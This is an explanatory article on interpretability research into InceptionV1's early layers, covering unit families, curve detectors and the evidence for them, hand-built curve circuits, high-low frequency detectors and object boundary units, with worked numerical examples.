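With no colour present, z is 0.5 and the unit fires. If any one colour reaches 0.5, the unit stops firing, and further colours don't change its output. The unit doesn't match the formula exactly, because three faint colours of 0.2 each add up to 0.6 and also stop it from firing, although none of them would do so alone.

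A detector for missing colour may help an image classifier because some photographs are greyscale, and the team suggests that greyscale may correlate with certain ImageNet categories. The team also points to a unit that detects black-and-white portraits.

### Small circles

Several units in mixed3a respond to small circles or eyes. They combine conv2d2's tiny curve detectors with its one primitive circle detector. Each curve has to excite the unit from its place on the circle. A curve that bulges upwards belongs at the top of the kernel, one that bulges left belongs on the left, and so on around the centre.

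As an invented example, suppose four curves each contribute 0.4 to such a unit, the primitive circle detector contributes 0.5, and the bias is −0.6. A complete circle gives 4 × 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.5. Half a circle, with two curves and no response from the circle detector, gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the unit still fires, but weakly. With a bias of −1, the unit would not fire for the half circle, so the bias determines how much of the circle must be visible.

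The circuit also shows why a shape can be hard to separate from an object at this stage. An eye in a small photograph is largely a dark circle, and the same curves help to detect both, so the survey groups eyes with small circles.

### Triangles

The triangle detectors in mixed3a combine two families from conv2d2, lines and shifted lines. Judging by the name, a shifted line lies off the centre of the unit's window. Three such lines, at suitable angles and on different sides of the centre, form a triangle.

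Some units look like triangle detectors, judging by their inputs and feature visualizations. Researchers found that later units often seem to use these, and other units for angles, simply as detectors of several edges at once. In other cases, a later unit combines them with many other inputs to detect a convex boundary, meaning an outline that bulges outwards.

A triangle detector adds up evidence for three lines, so it also responds to two of them and will be active at many corners that belong to no triangle. Such corners are common in photographs of dogs and furniture, while real triangles are rare. The stimulus that excites a unit most can therefore be a poor guide to its usual role, so it is worth checking the unit's outgoing weights as well as its incoming ones. The survey's interactive diagrams also list a unit's 50 strongest connections to the next layer. The team hoped this would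 also let readers check that it hadn't picked only the tidy examples.

### Fur, heads and the mixture in mixed3b

mixed3b is the last of the five layers and the hardest to characterize. It has object boundary detectors, early head detectors and elaborate shapes made from curves, none of which seem low-level. It also still has colour centre-surround units much like those two layers earlier.

One of InceptionV1's circuits detects fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. Its inputs are fur precursors in mixed3a, which respond to fur without the parting. An oriented fur detector combines them so that they converge in a particular way. For a vertical parting, for example, fur leaning one way would have to excite the unit on the left side of the kernel, and fur leaning the other way on the right. Swapping the sides would turn a convergence into a divergence. Both arrangements contain the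 same amount of each kind of fur, so a unit that only measured texture couldn't distinguish them.

The team thinks this circuit is probably quite specific to ImageNet, which has many dog categories. It would be of little use in a network trained on buildings, but Gabor filters and colour contrast appear whatever the photographs show.

Many units in mixed3b don't fit any family, and the team called them frustrating. They are too complex to describe simply in terms of edges and textures, but they aren't specific to an object. Some seem to be early steps towards detecting an animal's body part, but they also respond to many other things.

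### How the team assigned the families

The team sorted units into families without a fixed scoring rule, using feature visualizations, dataset examples, how each unit combines features from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. The team describes the families as ad hoc groups of units that seemed similar to people. Their main purpose is to help researchers find their way around. The team published the families as data files, one for each layer.

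Some labels rest on whole articles about the units, and many others on a few minutes of cursory inspection. The survey presents them all in the same format, but labels such as "line" and "curve" are based on more study than most. According to the contribution notes in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), Cammarata investigated the line families in detail and found a further type that he called cliff lines.

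Automatic labelling is an alternative to this kind of judgement. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) developed Network Dissection, which compares a unit's activity with Broden, a large collection of images in which people have marked the regions that show particular objects, parts, textures and colours. They applied it to several networks, including GoogLeNet.

The method scores each pair of unit and concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of the two holds. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the label with the highest score.

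The team compared its own families with Network Dissection's labels for mixed3b and found many disagreements. Units that looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors had labels for other things, with which they correlated only weakly. Often these were objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. For example, mixed3b:372 appears to detect whiskers that point to the left, but its best match in Network Dissection is "cat".

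The scoring rule makes such a label easy to produce. Suppose a cat covers 200 cells of an image and a unit fires on ten of them, all on the whiskers. The IoU is 10/200, or 0.05, which is enough to pass. If nobody has marked whiskers as a separate concept, "cat" may well get the highest score. The label is correct about where the unit fires, but the unit has responded to a few thin lines rather than the whole animal.

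Labels can be similarly misleading in the first layer. MIT CSAIL, where Zhou and Bau worked, published labels for another network, and only 13 of its 96 first-layer units pass the threshold. Five of these are labelled "veined", three "red" and one "sky". A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels at a time, so it can't detect a sky. The "sky" unit more likely responds to a colour that skies tend to have, and the "veined" units are probably edge or stripe filters.

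The hand-made families may still be wrong. The team's sorting depends on the judgement of a few people who already expected to find edges and curves, whereas Network Dissection applies the same rule to every unit and anyone can repeat the measurement. For mixed3b:372, the human reading is more plausible because it fits what a fifth-layer unit can detect. Where the two readings are equally plausible, only further tests of the unit can show which is right.

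### Whether the families are natural

The team suspected that some of its families reflect real divisions in the network, but it regarded many others as categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. It compared the project to Dmitri Mendeleev's sorting of the chemical elements, which was useful before anyone had a theory to explain it. The survey ends with the question of whether there is a "periodic table of low-level visual features" or only a helpful but somewhat arbitrary scheme. Dynamically Typed repeated this doubt, but called the work one of the most promising directions in explaining AI systems.

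The best evidence that some families are real comes from the way units divide among the parallel branches of an Inception module. Training, and not the team, determined which branch each feature ended up in. In *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021), the team reported that all nine detectors for black and white versus colour in mixed3a lie in its 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the nine had landed at random, the chance of this would be

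(32/256) × (31/255) × ... × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 400 million. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related units lie in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 units. The chance of that is smaller than one in 10²⁰.

The 5×5 branch also has the largest kernels, which is a confounding factor because some features may need them. But kernel size alone doesn't explain why colour gathers in this branch in one layer and curves in the next. If curves needed 5×5 kernels, we would expect the curves in mixed3a to be in its 5×5 branch too, but none are. The team proposes that a feedback loop forms during training, in which the first half of a branch learns features that the second half can use, and the second half comes to rely on whatever the first half supplies.

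The labels and the branches aren't entirely independent, because the team considered a unit's weights when assigning it to a family, and those weights depend on the branch. This could inflate the agreement somewhat, but is very unlikely to do so by a factor of millions. The result also doesn't show where one family ends and the next begins. The 30 curve-related units include units for circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as plain curves, and dividing them differently would fit the branches equally well.

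In the first two layers, colour features and Gabor filters differ in what they connect to as well as in how they look, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on the labels. The team applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of a later version of InceptionV1. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second appeared to be frequency, or how fine the detail is. Colour was also the strongest pattern in a copy trained on photographs of places.

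*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes a method that uses activations to find tuning dimensions without human labels. A tuning dimension is a property of the stimulus, such as orientation, that accounts for much of the variation in the responses of a group of units. The method recovered the known dimensions of an artificial set of Gabor filters and identified tuning dimensions in the first two layers of InceptionV1.

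These results support the simplest families much better than the elaborate ones. The families may also lack sharp boundaries, since properties such as orientation and frequency vary continuously and a family could be just a range that people have named. A survey of individual units also misses any feature that the network spreads across several of them, so Gorton later re-examined the same five layers with sparse autoencoders.

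## Curve detectors and the shapes built from them

Most labels in the survey of early vision come from brief inspection, but the team spent months studying the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, after first estimating a week. Gorton says they are likely the best-characterised units in InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, but an upward-bulging curve becomes a downward-bulging one, so curve orientations span a full 360 degrees. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, but the real ones leave some gaps.

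Training never rewarded the network for finding curves. It rewarded only the right category, which the network doesn't produce until several layers later.

The team distinguished four claims involved in calling these units curve detectors. First, the curve itself makes each unit fire, not something that tends to appear alongside curves. Second, each unit responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Third, it has no second, unrelated function. Fourth, the ten units together cover all orientations. The team didn't count similar units for circles, spirals, lines or sharp corners as curve detectors.

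### The seven arguments

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves:

1. Feature visualization: optimizing an image to activate one of the units reliably produces a curve.
2. Dataset examples: the photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect or slightly turned ones.
3. Synthetic examples: drawn curves activate a unit only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
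4. Joint tuning: as a photograph that activates one unit turns, that unit gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
5. Feature implementation: the weights from earlier layers form a readable procedure for detecting curves.
6. Feature use: the later units that rely on curve detectors respond to shapes that contain curves, and they use the detectors in the way one would expect.
7. Handwritten circuits: a person who understands the procedure can set all the weights by hand and get units that behave much like the originals.

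Nothing in the list is specific to curves, and neuroscientists have long used several of the same methods on cells in the visual system. The arguments also make up for one another's weaknesses. Feature visualization shows that curves cause the unit to fire, but only shows the most extreme response. Photographs show how the unit ordinarily behaves, but a curve in a photograph usually belongs to some object, such as a clock, and the unit might be responding to that object instead. Drawings of curves alone rule out this explanation, but nobody can draw every possible shape. The weights apply to every input, but interpreting them requires correct labels for the earlier units, and each curve detector has many small weights that nobody has explained.

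Olah and colleagues accept that the seven arguments do not rule out a second kind of stimulus that makes these units fire. They claim only that any such stimulus is rare or has a weaker effect.

### Photographs that activate mixed3b:379

Some of the experiments required a lot of manual work, so the team ran them on a single unit, mixed3b:379. Its pre-activation averages about −200 across ImageNet, and it fires in 11% of cases. Above zero, the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises, so strong responses are very rare.

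The content of photographs sampled at different activation levels changed gradually. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the unit's feature visualization, and the weak ones from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect. Pre-activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, so these curves lower the unit's pre-activation more than the absence of a curve does.

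Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He used four labels:

- "Curve" meant a curve in roughly the right orientation that crossed most of the image.
- "Imperfect curve" meant a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc.
- "Opposing curve" meant one more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.
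- "Unrelated" meant that the image had no curve.

The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit range of activation, so strong activations were far more common than in a random sample. Images with different labels fell in clearly different parts of the activation range, and almost all strong activations came from curves.

Many images that weakly activated mixed3b:379 had been labeled "unrelated". The team visualized which mixed3a units contributed to these activations, and many of the visualizations showed faint curves. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of images. The team suggested that the unit detects curves better than a person does in these cases.

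This last argument is partly circular because the pictures are made from the activity of mixed3a units, several of which are curve detectors. The pictures would show a curve whenever those units fired, whether or not the photograph contained one.

The rarity of strong activations also makes it hard to measure what fraction of all curves the unit detects. When the labels are scaled up to the whole dataset, most of the images counted as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all, but much of this could be due to labelling errors. Suppose that one image in 1,000 activates the unit strongly and 890 don't activate it. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the 890 as curves, there will be about nine false curves for each strong activation. For this reason, the team didn't publish the usual precision-recall curve.

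Instead, the team weighted each activation by its size. An activation a that occurs with probability density p(a) contributes a · p(a) to the unit's expected activation, and this is a rough measure of how much it affects later layers. The exponential distribution shows how much difference the weighting makes. If the mean activation among firing cases is s, the share of firings above a level t is e^(−t/s), but their share of the total activation is

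(1 + t/s) · e^(−t/s)

Activations above three times the mean would therefore make up about 5% of firings and 20% of the total.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the expected activation of mixed3b:379. The team considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images on which the unit misfires. That is plausible, but 45% is a large remainder, and one person's labels can't show whether it includes a second feature. The evidence that the unit detects curves is much better for strong activations than for weak ones.

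### Turned photographs and drawn curves

To test the whole family, the team rotated photographs that activated one unit and recorded the responses of the others. Each unit's response was bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and the next unit began to fire as the previous one stopped. This supports the idea that the units detect rotated versions of one feature, since rotating an image would not be expected to shift activity from a clock detector to the next unit in this way.

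The smooth transition also fits a more recent result from Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), who include Cammarata. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they studied the network's activations with block-sparse featurizers, which describe a feature by a small group of directions instead of a single one. Two directions are enough to represent every orientation θ as a point (cos θ, sin θ) on a ring. Fel and colleagues report that the known curve detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth set of activation patterns. If this is right, the ten units sample a continuous quantity at different places, and the number ten has no special meaning.

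Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, so the team also drew curves of varying orientation and radius and plotted each unit's response as a heat map. The drawings activated the units by up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Photographs seldom contain a stimulus as clear as a clean arc on a plain background. Further drawings with filled shapes and different colours confirmed that fill and colour matter little.

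The region of strong response on the heat maps forms a triangle because tightly bent curves activate a unit over a wide range of orientations, and nearly straight ones over a narrow range. A tightly bent curve contains more orientations, so it is more likely to include the one that activates the unit most. A piece of curve with length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so a 60-pixel piece turns through 115 degrees at a radius of 30 pixels, 57 degrees at 60 pixels, and 6 degrees at 600 pixels.

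The edges of the triangles are ragged, with thin streaks of high and low activation. A barely noticeable change in the drawing may alter the response by several standard deviations, so a unit that detects curves reliably in ordinary photographs can still be easy to fool. The team called the units fragile and found the same weakness in other families, as early as the Gabor-like units of conv2d1. If varying two parameters is enough to find such changes, the much larger space of pixel changes probably contains worse ones.

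A straight edge in the right orientation also activates the units somewhat, since it resembles a curve with a very large radius. To test whether the units respond to any shape with suitably oriented edges, the team drew angles, each made of two straight arms. The responses formed two lines on the heat map, one for each arm, where that arm lay along the tangent of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the lines met, which is where the angle most resembled the curve. As the team rounded the corner in steps, the peak response rose each time and the gap between the two lines gradually filled in.

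The units thus respond to partial matches, but more strongly to a real arc. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) makes a similar point about another network, where a corner may partly activate arc detectors because it is tangent to the matching arc at its end points.

The team introduced the radial tuning curve to compare whole families. It plots a unit's response around a circle, where the direction from the centre shows the orientation of the stimulus and the distance shows the activation. Gorton later repeated the drawn-curve experiment and these plots on a copy of InceptionV1, after correcting small differences from the original that had noticeably changed the copy's behaviour. Each curve unit again responded to its own range of orientations.

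*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies radial tuning curves to curve detectors in vision transformers, which are newer networks that process an image as a set of patches. The researchers placed a drawn curve in every patch and, for each angle, kept the highest activation over all patches and curvatures. These maximums show which angles can activate a feature, but not how consistently, and they would hide the ragged edges that the earlier heat maps revealed.

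### Combing

In the feature visualizations, short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, both inwards and outwards, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this combing. The extra lines slightly increase the units' activation. Combing isn't limited to InceptionV1 or ImageNet, and it also appears in line detectors and almost every other shape derived from lines. The team also mentions weak evidence from biology. When researchers optimized images for a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective images showed a circle with lines sticking out of it.

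There are several possible explanations, and the team didn't favour any of them:

- Many curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock.
- Curve detectors may also help to detect fur.
- A line at right angles may provide more contrast with the curve than a plain background does.
- Combing may be a side effect of the way the network builds these units.

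The last explanation is based on the need to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture. Line and curve detectors seem to do this partly through weak inhibition from parallel lines on either side. In conv2d1, perpendicular lines inhibit edge detectors. Excitation by perpendicular lines may be an easy way to get a similar effect of limited strength, without setting aside units for it in the layer below.

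Combing also caused problems when the team used the curve units to trace curves in photographs. The traces were clear but had unwanted lines running off them at right angles. The team thought editing the circuit could probably remove these lines, and it didn't claim that its tracer could compete with specialized algorithms.

### From edges to curves

According to Rohin Shah's summary of *Curve Circuits* in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters form proto-lines, proto-lines form lines and early curves, and these combine into the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each stage, a unit has positive weights from units that detect simpler shapes along the tangent of the shape it detects.

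A curve that bulges upwards rises on the left, is horizontal at the top, and falls on the right. A unit that adds up short lines with these slopes, each in its proper position, responds to the curve. The same lines contribute little if they appear in the wrong positions.

The third layer, conv2d2, has two kinds of units that respond to curves. Concentric curve units prefer several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. The team believes they help later units tolerate a wide range of radii. Combed edge units respond to a long line with several shorter ones sticking out of it, as well as to curves. Later curve detectors use both kinds, and the combed edge units contribute to the combing in those detectors.

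By mixed3a, the network has curve detectors without the nested pattern, and these early detectors are among the main inputs to the curve detectors in mixed3b. When an early and a later detector share an orientation, the positive weights of the 5×5 kernel lie along the curve. Olah and colleagues note that if the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better.

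The size of the kernel helps explain this. Its outermost cells lie 16 pixels from the centre, and a curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by about 15 degrees over that distance. Early detectors rotated 15 degrees clockwise and counterclockwise therefore match the curve best at opposite ends of the kernel.

In conv2d2 and mixed3a, a curve unit responds to its own range of orientations and also, weakly, to the range 180 degrees away. The team calls these weaker responses echoes. The curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, probably because early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve.

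A unit with a small receptive field can easily confuse curves that bulge in opposite directions. Within the 19 pixels that a conv2d2 unit covers, a curve with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by less than one pixel, so the direction of its bulge is barely detectable. Across the 91 pixels that a mixed3b unit can cover, the same curve departs from a straight line by about 21 pixels.

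Inhibition can remove the remaining confusion. Suppose an early detector has an activation of 1 for its preferred curve and an echo of 0.3 for the opposite curve. A later unit weights this detector by +1 and the detector with the opposite orientation by −1.

| Curve in the image | Early detector, same orientation | Early detector, opposite orientation | Pre-activation of the later unit | After ReLU |
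|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Opposite | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 |

The later unit keeps most of its response to the preferred curve and loses the echo entirely. The same result follows if one writes the early detector's response as a sum of two waves:

f(θ) = a cos θ + b cos 2θ

Here θ is the angle between the curve and the preferred orientation. The second wave repeats after half a turn, so it raises the response at 0 and 180 degrees alike. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.65, f is 1 at 0 degrees and 0.3 at 180 degrees, as in the table. Subtracting the opposite detector gives

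f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) = 2a cos θ

and the wave that caused the echo has gone. This is an idealization, since the trained weights don't balance so exactly and the curve detectors have other inputs. Still, a description in terms of waves may be more than a convenience. Fel and colleagues report that the curve manifold contains additional Fourier modes, meaning components that repeat several times in one full turn.

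### Shapes made of curves

Mixed3b contains curve detectors as well as units that detect circles, spirals, S-shapes and divots. Units in the same layer don't feed each other, so the units for these shapes use the early curve detectors in mixed3a rather than the curve detectors in mixed3b. The next layer, mixed4a, combines the outputs of the mixed3b curve detectors to detect more complex shapes.

These shapes differ mainly in where each curve belongs in the kernel. In a circle, such as the small circles of mixed3a, every curve bulges away from the centre. An S-shape consists of two opposite curves joined end to end. In a spiral, the curves tighten towards the middle.

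The team also found units that detect curves facing away from the middle of the window, and called them evolutes, using the geometric term in a new sense. Swapping a circle's top and bottom curves, and its left and right ones, gives roughly this arrangement, so the two shapes differ only in where the curves lie.

These uses are also evidence that the curve detectors respond to curves. If mixed3b:379 really detected clocks, there would be no good reason for it to contribute to a spiral detector exactly where the spiral has a matching curve. However, one later unit could use a detector for its curves while another used it for something else, and following the strongest connections might not reveal a rare second use.

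*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* examined the same kind of construction in another network by removing weights. One unit in that network, conv4:53, responds to parts of circles. The researchers searched for the weights needed to preserve its response to particular arcs. Arcs with different rotations depended on separable sets of weights, while arcs with the same rotation but different sizes shared one set. One would expect this if the unit combines detectors that each respond most strongly to one orientation, across a wide range of radii.

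In mixed4a, curve detectors begin to represent three-dimensional form. Several units in the layer respond to curves, many of them in its 5×5 branch, but the team thinks they correspond more to particular objects than to abstract shapes. On a radial tuning curve, one of these units, mixed4a:406, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the team prefers to call it a detector for tilted circles.

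A circle seen at an angle looks like an ellipse, with gentle curves above and below and tight ones at its two ends. The tight curves might explain the extra angles, though the team doesn't say so. Drawn arcs alone would have been a poor guide to this unit, because they test responses to orientation and radius, and none of the drawings contained the combination of arcs that forms a cup's rim.

The team used unit mixed4a:406 to show how subjective labels can be. In most layers, it is clear whether a unit detects an abstract shape, such as a curve, or an object, such as a coffee cup, but in mixed4a the researcher has to make a judgement.

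### A network built by hand

If the account of tangents and opposing curves is right, it should be possible to build curve detectors from it without training. Olah made a first version, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*, which calls the result an "artificial artificial neural network". A small Python program filled in the weights. In his slides, Olah describes the network as a clean-room reimplementation of hundreds of units over five layers, using a software term for reproducing what a program does without copying its code.

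Shah reports that one author set the circuit's parameters without looking at those in the original network. There are around 50,000, far too many to choose one at a time. Most of them follow from rotation, because the families contain rotated copies of nearly the same unit, and Shah estimates that this reduces what has to be understood by a factor of about 50. That leaves the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters, many of which repeat the tangent rule.

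The team tested both sets of curve units on drawn curves, and the hand-built units approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. A wrong account of how tangents combine would be unlikely to produce working detectors, so this result rules out the possibility that the team's explanation of the weights was merely appealing. The trained network could still use another method as well, because different weights can give similar responses to the same drawings.

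The hand-built units were also less robust to colour and texture than the originals. Their weights reproduce the circuit's geometry but not everything that makes it work on photographs. According to the contribution notes in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata had studied how shape units in successive layers take input from increasingly sophisticated texture and "cosmetic" units. These inputs are harder to summarize than a tangent rule, and some may be among the small weights.

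A harder test is to replace the trained units with the hand-built ones and see whether the network still classifies photographs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that doing so mostly recovered the original performance. He gives no figure and says that image models are outside his main area. Any figure would also need to be compared with the network's accuracy when the curve units are removed altogether. If the network lost little accuracy without them, even poor substitutes could recover most of its performance.

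Nanda suggests several ways to continue this work. One is to add colour to the hand-built detectors and measure how much of the performance they can recover. Another is to build other circuits by hand, starting with other units in early vision. He also suggests causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood. It replaces activations that should be interchangeable if an explanation is correct, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. He expects applying it to curve circuits would take significant conceptual work, because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create for images.

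## High-low frequency detectors and object boundaries

Curves are an obvious thing for a vision network to detect, and neuroscientists had already found cells in animals that respond to them. This left open whether the team's methods work only for features that people would have guessed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a feature that the team had not guessed. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues write that these units confused them at first but seem simple in retrospect.

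### What the fifteen units respond to

In the feature visualizations of these units, a high-frequency pattern fills one half of the image and a low-frequency pattern fills the other. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance, so fine texture has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one.

The team also optimized a batch of images together for mixed3a:136, rewarding differences between them. The contrast in frequency remained in all of them. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but the team thinks they probably lie outside the part of the window that has much effect on the unit. The team would have expected this batch to show signs of anything else the unit was sensitive to. However, the search favours strong responses, so it could miss a stimulus that excites the unit only moderately.

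In many of the photographs that activate mixed3a:136 most, a blurred background lies behind a detailed, in-focus object, such as the lattice of a microphone, the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The metal and the screen belong to the same device, and a watermark is not an object in the scene. The unit therefore responds to a change of texture, whether or not an object ends there.

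In a photograph, a sharp object usually differs from its blurred background in colour and brightness too, so the team generated artificial images with a fine texture in one half and a coarse texture in the other. They rotated the pattern through a full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, to check that a unit's preferred orientation didn't depend on a particular pair of textures. Each unit responded clearly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered all 360 degrees. As with curves, half a turn produces a different stimulus, because it moves the fine texture to the other side.

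There is less evidence for high-low frequency detectors than for curve detectors. The article has no set of hand-labelled images like the 800 Cammarata labelled for curve detectors, so its evidence is better for the units' strong responses than for their weak ones. It also doesn't include a hand-built version of the circuit, although Olah and colleagues say all seven of their arguments about curve detectors would work here with some changes.

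### Two groups of inputs

There are at least two ways to build such a detector. The layer below might already contain small detectors for a change of texture in a particular direction, which mixed3a could line up along the boundary, much as it lines up short curves to make a longer one. Alternatively, the layer below might contain only units for fine texture and units for coarse texture, with no preferred direction, and the direction would come from how mixed3a arranges them in space.

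These two designs would produce different weights. In the first, a small detector for the right direction would have a stripe of positive weights along the boundary. In the second, each input would have positive weights on one side of the kernel and negative weights on the other.

Most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 to mixed3a:110 fit the second design. The other detectors' inputs also fall into the same two groups of conv2d2 units, one that responds to generally high-frequency textures and one that responds to generally low-frequency textures. Detectors with different orientations combine these units in different arrangements.

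To check that the groups were real, the team used NMF to factor the weights into two components, a high-frequency HF-factor and a low-frequency LF-factor. Each factor is a weighted mixture of conv2d2 units. The five largest weights range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor, so the LF-factor spreads its weight more evenly. Factoring the expanded weights from conv2d1, one layer earlier, also gave a high-frequency and a low-frequency mixture.

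Feature visualizations of the two factors show a generic fine texture and a generic coarse one. It isn't clear from these images alone whether a factor responds to high frequencies in general or only to the texture shown, so the team also made artificial images, each with a single frequency, and rotated them to different angles. The factors' responses depended on the frequency but little on the angle. Averaged over all angles, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. The team had built each image from two crossed waves, so rotating it changed it slightly, which caused some of the remaining dependence on angle.

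The team's caveat about bottlenecks applies here, because the bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a might make the two factors look cleaner than they are. But Szegedy and colleagues list 96 channels for the bottleneck in this branch, so it could pass on up to 96 independent mixtures of conv2d2 units, and its size would not reduce them to two.

The unit conv2d2:181 doesn't fit the scheme neatly. It already responds to a contrast between textures, so we would expect it to contribute in the first way, with a solid positive stripe down the middle of its kernel to mixed3a:70. Its actual weights resemble those of a high-frequency input, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The team guesses that conv2d2:181 responds more strongly to high frequencies despite its spatial structure, and that mixed3a:70 uses it for that reason. The case shows that a unit's label doesn't always predict how the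 next layer uses it.

### How the arrangement sets the direction

NMF also gives a spatial map for each factor. Where the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it, and the reverse holds on the other side. The two maps are nearly exact opposites, so a single map S can stand for both:

z = b + Σ_d S(d) · [h(d) − l(d)]

Here d is a position in the kernel, h(d) and l(d) are the activations of the HF-factor and the LF-factor at that position, and b is the bias. The difference h − l measures how fine the texture is. The unit adds up this difference on one side of the kernel and subtracts it on the other.

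The team noticed that the columns of weights often follow a 1-2-1 pattern, as in the Sobel filter, a standard kernel for finding edges in brightness. A Sobel filter for vertical edges has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its left column, zeros in the middle and −1, −2, −1 on the right. Applying it to fineness instead of brightness gives an idealized high-low frequency detector, which in this invented example has a bias of −4.

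| Texture in the window | Fineness: left, centre, right | Weighted sum | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 1, 0, −1 | 8 | 4 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | −1, 0, 1 | −8 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth everywhere | −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |

Rotating the texture in the first row by an angle α reduces the weighted sum to 8 cos α, provided the change stays gradual. With a bias of −4, the unit fires only within 60 degrees of its preferred orientation. If the two textures differ only half as much, the sum never exceeds 4 and the unit doesn't fire. Rotating the map S gives a detector for another orientation without changing the two factors.

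The trained weights differ from this scheme in small ways. For example, the HF-factor also seems to respond slightly to bright green and magenta. The team thinks this may be why the fine-textured side of the visualizations contains only those colours.

### Object boundaries in mixed3b

The next layer, mixed3b, uses these detectors mainly to find where objects end. Of the twenty mixed3b units with the strongest combined weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. The detectors also contribute to units for bumps, divots, lines and curves, to the hourglass detector mixed3b:365, and to mixed3b:276, which compares the texture in the centre of its window with the texture around it.

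An object boundary detector combines more kinds of evidence than an edge detector does. The unit mixed3b:345, which responds to vertical boundaries, has positive weights from edge detectors, colour contrast units, units for the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors. None of these is reliable alone, since an edge may be a stripe on a shirt and a change of texture may be a watermark. A place where several of them respond together is more likely to be an object's border.

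The weights from the high-low frequency detectors to mixed3b:345 form a vertical line. They are positive whichever side has the fine texture, so the expanded weights through these detectors cancel. The article groups the detectors by boundary angle alone and shows their weights to mixed3b:345 and three other boundary units. The weights within each group are very similar, so the response of the other three units also depends little on which side has the fine texture.

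Inhibition adds information about where an object continues. The double boundary detector mixed3b:314 has positive weights where a boundary at a certain angle belongs and negative weights where a boundary would interrupt the object. For example, a unit for a vertical bar could take positive input from vertical boundaries on the left and right of its window and negative input from a horizontal boundary across the middle, so two stacked blocks would excite it less than one tall bar.

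*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls the boundary detectors the apparent "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors. Training preserves a feature only if it helps later layers, so we can ask which later feature explains an earlier one. The weights support this answer, but neither article reports what happens to the boundary units when the high-low frequency detectors are removed. The boundary units might still detect most boundaries using edges and colour contrast. The high-low frequency detectors also have uses beyond mixed3b, since larger versions appear in mixed4a as units 93, 245, 301 and 392.

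### The same detectors in other networks

Researchers looked for high-low frequency detectors in other image classifiers and found individual units that closely resembled those in InceptionV1. These detectors are a better test of universality than edge or curve detectors because nobody expected them, so researchers are less likely to read them into a network out of habit.

| Network | Layer | Depth in the network |
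|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

Depth here means the layer's index divided by the number of layers. Each network has its own family of detectors covering the full circle, although the exact orientations vary. The team also found candidate detectors for three orientations in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

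The agreement in depth is less precise than it looks. AlexNet has only eight main layers, so its figure gives little information beyond placing the detectors in the second layer. Similar units also occur in later layers, both in AlexNet and in InceptionV1 (in mixed4a).

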